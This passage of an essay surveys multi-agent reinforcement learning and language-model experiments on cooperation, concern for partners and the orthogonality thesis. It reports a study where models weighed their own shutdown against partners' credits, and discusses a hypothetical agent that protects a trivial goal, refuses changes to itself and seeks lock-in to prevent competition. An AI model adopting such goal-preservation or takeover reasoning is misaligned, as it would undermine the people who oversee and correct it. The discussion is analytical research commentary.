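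Training with a wider range of partners might teach the agent to follow only reliable ones. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around, and they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, fixed this. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found misgeneralised goals even in agents trained in randomly varied grid worlds. Agents were more robust when training concentrated on the situations where they fell furthest short of the best possible result.

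Following the expert bot isn't cooperation, because the bot gains nothing from it, but agents could learn to cooperate in the same way. If helping a partner always increased an agent's reward during training, the agent might learn to value the partner's success, to help when it expects something in return, or just to repeat the actions that helped.

### How to tell concern for a partner from habit

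A hypothetical agent has learned to open the left gate of two so that its partner can reach food. The partner then brings some back. The experimenter stops the agent's learning and changes the situation in three ways.

| What the agent has learned | Partner's food moves behind the right gate | Partner no longer needs food | Partner stops bringing food back |
|---|---|---|---|
| To value the partner's success | Opens the right gate | Leaves both gates shut | Keeps helping |
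| To help for a return | Opens the right gate | Opens a gate only if food still comes back | Stops helping once it can tell |
| A habit of opening the left gate | Opens the left gate | Opens the left gate | Opens the left gate |

Moving the food would distinguish concern from habit, which removing the return would not do. The experimenter would also have to check that the agent can operate the right gate, for instance by putting the agent's own food there. Otherwise, the agent might fail to help only because it didn't know how.

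An agent could still pass most versions of such a test through a broader habit, such as opening whichever gate is nearest its partner's food. Shah and colleagues' definition of a goal doesn't require the agent to represent the goal internally or to desire it, so under that definition a habit that adapts to enough changes is hard to distinguish from a goal.

Some recent experiments include parts of this test. In a cooperative foraging game, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) moved the goals to places the agents hadn't seen in training. Agents trained by self-play or fictitious co-play failed even with familiar partners. They might have learned to go to particular places together, or become confused, as the agent with the upside-down view did. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) recommends training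 agents in many environments so that they can cooperate with new partners. Agents trained this way coped with the moved goals in the foraging game but still did worse with a new partner.

Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, tested whether agents learn when cooperation is pointless. In one game, two agents had to stand on the same corner of a grid to get any reward there. Each corner was worth 1 or 0 to each agent, while an agent that went to the centre alone got 0.2. When the two agents' rewards were at different corners, the sensible choice was the centre. An agent trained with PPO chose correctly less than 30 per cent of the time, and agents trained by other methods also kept trying to cooperate.

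This looks like a habit, since going to a corner that the partner doesn't want helps neither of them. It could also be a gamble, because a corner worth 1 is a better bet than the centre if the partner will come with probability above 0.2. But the agents got an only slightly noisy signal of what their partner wanted, so uncertainty probably isn't the whole explanation. Taylor-Davies and colleagues' own method, which learns to choose goals separately from learning how to reach them, adjusted better to the partner.

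An agent may also observe that its partner needs help and still not help. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) trained agents to keep their internal state healthy. In three simple environments, seeing a partner's distress wasn't enough, and agents helped only when that distress also worsened their own state. This coupling works like a prosocial reward, so the experiment shows what produced helping but not whether the agents would keep helping if the coupling were removed.

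Observing an agent in several groups could give a more precise answer. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that agent i in a group of n maximises

Rᵢ = rᵢ + [λᵢ / (n − 1)] Σ rₖ

where rᵢ is the agent's own reward, the sum adds up the other agents' rewards, and λᵢ is its level of altruism. If an agent always brings apples to a partner that likes apples, it might be altruistic or might enjoy moving apples. Pairing it with a partner that likes plums helps to tell. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that, under certain conditions, observing agents in different groups is enough to separate their own rewards from their altruism.

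Their model assumes that agents know each other's rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. The agents that learned to reciprocate in the prisoner's dilemma would break the second assumption, because they cooperated with some partners and defected against others. An agent acting purely from habit might not be maximising any combination of its own and others' rewards.

### Tests on language models

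Researchers have gone further with language models, though human text affects the results. *You Only Align Once* (2026) trained a model to cooperate in one game, then put 100 copies into a different game that involved trading and told them to exploit others. The copies succeeded in 91.5 per cent of trades, compared with 21.6 per cent for the model without the cooperation training. The paper interprets this as a cooperative disposition. But a trade can benefit both sides, so the result shows that the behaviour transferred without showing that the model valued its partners' success.

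Perrault and Wilder (2026) designed the experiments in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* to separate concern for a partner from expected benefit. Three language models chose how to divide tasks and credits with another model, in an imaginary world where a model that ran out of credits was shut down. The researchers sometimes told the model that future partners would see its choice, which gave it a reason to build a reputation. They also varied how they described the partner, for instance calling it a "continuation" or a "fork" of the model while keeping the rest of the description unchanged.

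GPT-5.6 Sol gave more to its partners when its choices were public, which suggests that it was acting partly for future benefit. It often accepted its own shutdown to give a "continuation" 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a "fork". Perrault and Wilder conclude that it cared about partners it regarded as close to itself. The word "continuation" may instead have made it treat the credits as its own.

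Claude Fable 5.1 usually valued its partner's credits as much as its own, whether or not its choices were public. Perrault and Wilder attribute most of this to concern for the partner, but a habit of generosity would also persist in private. The model was more willing to let a partner be shut down if the partner spent its spare credits on video games, so its behaviour depended on what the partner was like.

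Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in wording easily alter current models' behaviour, and that nobody knows these models' preferences, so credits may not work as an incentive. Agents trained from scratch would avoid part of this problem, because the designer knows exactly what earned them reward. Nobody seems to have run the full gate test on such agents yet.

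## Whether the results bear on the orthogonality thesis

Cooperation in these experiments often depends more on what earns reward than on how capable the agents are, which looks like support for the orthogonality thesis. Written out as an argument, it goes:

1. With the same learner, changing the incentives changes how much agents cooperate.
2. With the same incentives, making the learner more capable does not reliably make agents cooperate more.
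3. Small agents trained from scratch are informative about much more intelligent ones.
4. Therefore, intelligence does not by itself bring prosocial goals.

The argument's premises are about cooperation and its conclusion is about goals, so it also has to assume that agents with prosocial goals would cooperate more than agents without them. This is plausible but not certain. In Yasir and colleagues' stag hunt, a single network that controlled both agents and collected their joint reward still settled for the plants instead of the stag. Agents can therefore fail to cooperate because cooperating is difficult, rather than because they are indifferent to each other's reward.

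The conclusion is also narrower than the thesis. It is only that intelligence need not lead to concern for others, while Bostrom claims that intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If intelligence always led to curiosity, for example, the thesis could be false even if the conclusion were true.

### How well the first two premises hold up

The first premise has the most support, in games from Pong to Cleanup. It may even be trivial, since reinforcement learning is a procedure for finding behaviour that earns reward. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, treats this feature as a reason to believe the thesis. For almost any reward function, training can produce a system that is excellent at earning that reward, provided the reward isn't too rare. Some game-playing programs have learned to circle indefinitely, skilfully collecting points for no sensible purpose.

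Dung's inference from reward to goal relies on the view that having a goal is just showing a certain pattern of behaviour. Someone who agrees with Turner that reward shapes an agent without becoming its aim can accept everything about the circling programs and still reject that inference. Dung also leaves open whether many different reward functions could train the wide range of real-world abilities a superintelligence would have.

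The second premise depends on the word "reliably". In Gathering, a larger network fired more, which is enough to refute the claim that capability always increases cooperation. But there is also good evidence against the premise. Better learning rules turned defection into cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and XLand agents cooperated more with each other after more training. An opponent could argue that the premise lumps together different abilities, and that a better grasp of how others will respond makes agents cooperate even though better aim doesn't.

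That argument seems right but incomplete. With the same abilities, learning-aware agents extorted independent learners, and the XLand agents were more likely to dominate barely trained versions of themselves. This is a difficulty for opponents of the thesis, because if capability had brought concern for others, the weaker partners should have benefited too.

### What a small agent can prove

Bostrom and Armstrong defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which agents are possible, and one example is enough to show that a kind of agent is possible. Suppose two Cleanup agents have the same kind of network, but one has a selfish reward and the other a prosocial one. If reward gives an agent its goal, these agents show that two agents of about the same ability can have different goals, at least at the level of ability these two have.

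Hardly anyone disputes the thesis for agents of limited intelligence. Armstrong points out that one can always make an agent less efficient, so the thesis needs defending only for highly intelligent agents.

Low intelligence also restricts an agent's goals in a way that high intelligence may not. Bostrom allows that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because it would have to store them and use them in making decisions. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, an online essay, gives the example of a worm with 302 neurons, which can have the goal of avoiding heat but not of getting a job, because it has no concept of a job. If the small default network in Gathering similarly couldn't represent another agent's welfare, its lack of concern for its rival tells us little about what a larger mind would care about.

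Armstrong's own case for the thesis doesn't use experiments. To deny the thesis, Armstrong argues, one has to believe that there is some goal G for which all of the following hold:

- No pattern of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient agent to pursue G.
- A human society with huge resources, a million years and a strong motive to build such an agent would fail.
- Nobody could build an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions.

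The last item follows because one could connect an oracle to an ordinary agent with goal G. The agent would ask the oracle which action best achieves G and then take it, so together they would amount to a superintelligent agent with that goal. If this reasoning is sound, the thesis is true whatever happens in Gathering or Harvest, and experiments with those games are unlikely to reveal a mistake in the reasoning if there is one.

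The small agents can be evidence about which goals are likely, as opposed to possible, if whatever would give advanced agents their goals already affects simple ones to some extent. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people confuse claims about possibility with claims about likelihood, and that arguments for the first have almost no bearing on the second. In one informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one, although with different wording 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility.

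It also distinguishes a correlation between intelligence and goals from convergence, in which more intelligent agents have more predictable motivations. Experimenters could look for convergence by checking whether agents from separate training runs become more alike as they become more capable. In Hanabi, agents trained with other-play alone diverged instead, and larger networks from different runs coordinated less well with each other. They differed in their conventions rather than their goals, but the same comparison would work for goals if someone could measure them.

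### How far the results should change anyone's mind

Evidence should move a person towards one view and away from another only if it is more likely on the first. The calculation below compares three views about intelligence and concern for others:

- **No link:** intelligence doesn't bring concern for others by itself.
- **Gradual link:** every increase in capability brings a little more concern.
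- **Reflective link:** concern comes with the ability to reflect on one's own goals, which the agents in these experiments lack.

The evidence is that more capable agents did not reliably cooperate more under the same incentives. Suppose someone starts with equal belief in the three views and assigns this result the invented probabilities in the third column. To apply Bayes' rule, they multiply each starting belief by the probability of the result if that view is true, then rescale the products to add up to 100 per cent.

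| View | Belief before | Probability of the result | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link | 33% | 0.90 | 44% |
| Gradual link | 33% | 0.30 | 15% |
| Reflective link | 33% | 0.85 | 41% |

The results reduce support for the gradual link by more than half and increase support for the other two views almost equally. Someone who had already ruled out the gradual link and was evenly split between the other two would raise their belief in no link from 50 per cent to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.85), or about 51 per cent. More experiments of the same kind wouldn't help much to distinguish between those two, because the results would also be likely under both.

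The size of the fall in belief in the gradual link depends on treating network size and training time as reasonable stand-ins for intelligence. Someone who doubts this might put the probability of the result, if the gradual link holds, at 0.70 instead of 0.30. Their belief in the link would then fall only from 33 to 29 per cent.

A result that is much more likely under one of the two remaining views than the other would be far more useful. Suppose an agent that could reflect on its goals, and had never learned from human data, gave up reward to help a partner in a situation where helping had never increased its reward. If the probability of this were 0.05 with no link and 0.50 with a reflective link, someone who thought the two views equally likely should lower their belief in no link from 50 to 9 per cent.

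### Moral insight and reflection

Müller and Cannon (2021) defend the idea of a reflective link in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal, from general intelligence, which can also reconsider the goal. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence but doubt it for general intelligence.

Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved Go-playing program. On the usual view, this program could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that bribing its opponent would help, but never that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. They ask why a program that can think about its power supply can't also think about whether winning is worth it. An adult playing chess with a child can do this, and may decide to let the child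 win.

This objection greatly weakens the third premise. Nearly all the experiments measured how well agents earned a given reward, which is instrumental intelligence. No agent in Gathering, for example, considered sharing the apples and decided against it. The results are therefore consistent with what Müller and Cannon already accept.

Peter Railton places the link between intelligence and ethics earlier, in learning itself. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond appropriately. In a passage that Dung quotes, Railton considers the hypothesis that the fully developed forms of this capacity and the capacity to respond to evidence have a common root. If so, removing the ethical part from a generally intelligent system would seriously damage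 the rest. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. The claim is about what tends to happen as intelligence develops, so it is compatible with the possibility of an immoral superintelligence.

Dung answers both objections by arguing that the thesis is about goals, not moral understanding. A superintelligence might give the best possible answers to moral questions while caring only about making paperclips. It could reflect on that goal as well as anyone, but it would have no motive to change it, because a different goal would lead to fewer paperclips. Dung thinks that to undermine the thesis, one would have to show that some problem-solving ability can't exist, or can't be learned, without a particular final goal.

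The obvious difficulty is that people revise their goals after thinking about them. Dung first replies that a person's real final goals may be basic drives, such as the need for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers starve themselves for a cause. Dung also replies that training may fix an artificial system's goals by a process unrelated to its reasoning, which may not happen in people. This reply is better, but it again depends on the assumption that the reward determines the goal.

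Moral internalism challenges Dung's distinction between understanding and caring. It is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. If there are also objective moral truths, and a superintelligence would know them, it seems to follow that a superintelligence would be moral. Both views have substantial support among specialists in the foundations of ethics, with about 65 per cent leaning towards objective moral truths and about 41 per cent towards internalism in a 2020 survey that Dung cites. Dung replies that internalism only restricts what we may call a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist would conclude that it hadn't really made the judgement, but internalism wouldn't have prevented the killing.

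Bostrom makes a related point using Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at prediction and planning. If "intelligence" means only those skills, his strange preference doesn't make him less intelligent. Part of the disagreement with Müller and Cannon is therefore about which kind of intelligence advanced systems would have, and neither side can settle that by choosing a definition.

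The experiments give a small argument against a link between understanding others and caring about them. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that an agent might be unable to model social behaviour well without developing some real sense of social responsibility. Dung asks for this kind of precondition. But Morri and colleagues' agent used the same estimate of its partner's interests to help and to harm, and the two cases differed only in a plus or minus sign.

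This is an existence proof only for a very simple kind of understanding, and Morri and colleagues themselves wrote the sign into the agent. Railton could reply that the link appears only when both capacities are fully developed.

### Goals and abilities that develop together

Other objections don't involve moral insight. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an online essay, grants that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't imply human morality. But it denies that a self-improving, reflective intelligence would keep a trivial goal it happened to pick up in training.

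The essay argues that a fixed goal such as making paperclips would put an agent at a competitive disadvantage. The agent would have to keep its concept of a paperclip stable while its understanding of physics changed completely, and keep treating paperclips as its final goal after discovering that the goal was an accident. It would also have to refuse changes to itself that made it more adaptable, while competing with agents that had no such constraints. The essay concludes that selection favours agents that value intelligence and keeping their options open. It predicts that the winners will pursue ever greater intelligence, but not that they will be kind.

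*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats lock-in as the hardest objection. An agent with a trivial goal, such as making paperclips, might need to win only once, after which it could prevent any further competition. The essay argues that keeping control forever would demand more and more intelligence. That may be true, but an agent can become more intelligent to protect its original goal, so the argument doesn't explain why the goal would change. A reader separately objects in a comment that ants do very well without much intelligence, and that fast, numerous, simple agents might outcompete clever ones.

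None of the experiments tests this view. The essay already accepts that intelligence doesn't bring prosocial goals, and the trained agents couldn't change their own reward functions. In XLand, modified copies of stronger agents replaced weaker ones during training, but agents were scored on tasks that people had defined, so selection favoured being good at assigned goals rather than having goals that helped an agent survive.

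The essay lists results that would count against it, such as agents optimising for intelligence routinely losing to agents with narrow goals in complex environments. Researchers could test this on a small scale by letting selection act on reward functions, as Wang and colleagues did. Some agents would be rewarded only for collecting apples and others for improving their predictions of the world, and each agent's number of offspring would depend on how many apples it collected.

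*Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* makes a more modest argument that applies directly to reinforcement learning. It separates an agent's "revealed" goal, which an observer infers from what the agent was selected for, from its "internal" goals, which the agent represents in its own model of the world. Animals don't aim to spread their genes, but their internal goals developed because those goals served that end. The essay argues that internal goals and the models that express them develop together under the same pressure, whether from evolution or training. If so, it makes little sense to imagine an agent's intelligence growing while its goals stay fixed.

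The experiments don't support the stronger, more general claim, suggested by a reader of that essay, that agents whose whole world is an iterated prisoner's dilemma will converge on cooperation as a value. Independent learners in that world converged on defection, and Weis and colleagues' agents cooperated or defected depending on which partners they had met in training. The game allows many stable outcomes, so narrowing down an agent's likely behaviour requires specifying its co-players and learning rule as well as its environment.

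### When some goals are harder to learn

Jessica Taylor points out that the phrase "could in principle" in Bostrom's definition is ambiguous. Perhaps an agent exists for every combination of intelligence and goal, but some combinations are much more natural and likely than others. One possible reason is how an agent works.

*Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, meaning that people could build a system for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, meaning that one system could switch between arbitrary goals while running. Runtime orthogonality is easy to picture in an agent that plans with an explicit model of the world. If someone changes the part that scores outcomes, the agent can immediately use the same knowledge for the new goal. A Q-network, by contrast, mixes its knowledge of the game with the value of apples, so it would have to learn again for a new goal.

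XLand's agent came close to runtime orthogonality, but only within the small range of goals its designers had provided.

The most relevant results are those where changing the reward changed how well agents learned. Sharing rewards slowed early learning in Dota 2, and some prosocial agents in Melting Pot did very little.

This counts to some extent against the claim that a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it, at least for these learning methods. It doesn't support the hope that intelligence brings kindness, because the prosocial reward made agents less competent in those games. In Cleanup, however, only the prosocial agents learned to do well. Which reward produces the more skilful agent therefore varies from game to game, and nobody has an independent way to tell when two rewards are equally difficult.

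### Cooperation as a means

Even if capability had increased cooperation in every experiment, a supporter of the thesis could reasonably reply that an agent that wants only apples for itself will cooperate if that gets it more apples. Bostrom expects intelligent agents with very different final goals to pursue many of the same intermediate ones, because these are useful for almost any final goal. Armstrong includes among them the ability to cooperate with similarly capable agents, and skill at negotiating and threatening.

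Armstrong's phrase "of similar ability" fits the results well. In XLand and the iterated prisoner's dilemma, capable agents tended to cooperate with equally capable partners and exploit weaker ones. Someone who believed the thesis would have expected this, so it isn't evidence against it.

*Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* accepts that factual knowledge can't supply a final goal, but finds that argument weak when applied to how an agent pursues its goal. Morality might then shape the means an agent chooses. Reciprocity does restrain selfish agents towards each other, but it didn't protect the independent learners, which had no effective way to retaliate.

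An agent might also adopt as a final goal something that began as a means. Bostrom describes an agent that loses good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its word. Such an agent might make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. The first LOLA agents could read each other's parameters, which is part of what this requires, but no agent in these experiments could rewrite its own goals. Even if an agent could give itself the goal of keeping promises, that is not the same as caring about the people or agents it made them to.

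Reinforcement learning might do something similar without any such decision, if an agent that was always rewarded for helping came to value helping for its own sake. This is probably the best argument that cooperation in these experiments is relevant to final goals. But the goal would then come from what training had rewarded, and a more capable agent rewarded for attacking could acquire the opposite goal.

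### Language models in public goods games

In a public goods game, each player can keep its money or put it in a pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among everyone. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that models that reason step by step before answering cooperated less than models that don't. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a repeated version where models could also choose a group that allowed punishment. In Affonso's wider 2026 comparison, capability benchmarks didn't predict how cooperative a model was. These systems can at least produce something like the reflection that the small agents lack, so the results could count against Müller and Cannon if greater intelligence made the reasoning models less generous. But the experiments don't separate the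 effect of intelligence from the effects of human text and later training. A model that keeps the money after reasoning may be repeating the standard analysis from economics textbooks in its training data, and a generous model may be repeating what people say about sharing. Models with and without step-by-step reasoning also differ in how their developers trained them, and it isn't clear that points in an imaginary game are an incentive for a model at all.
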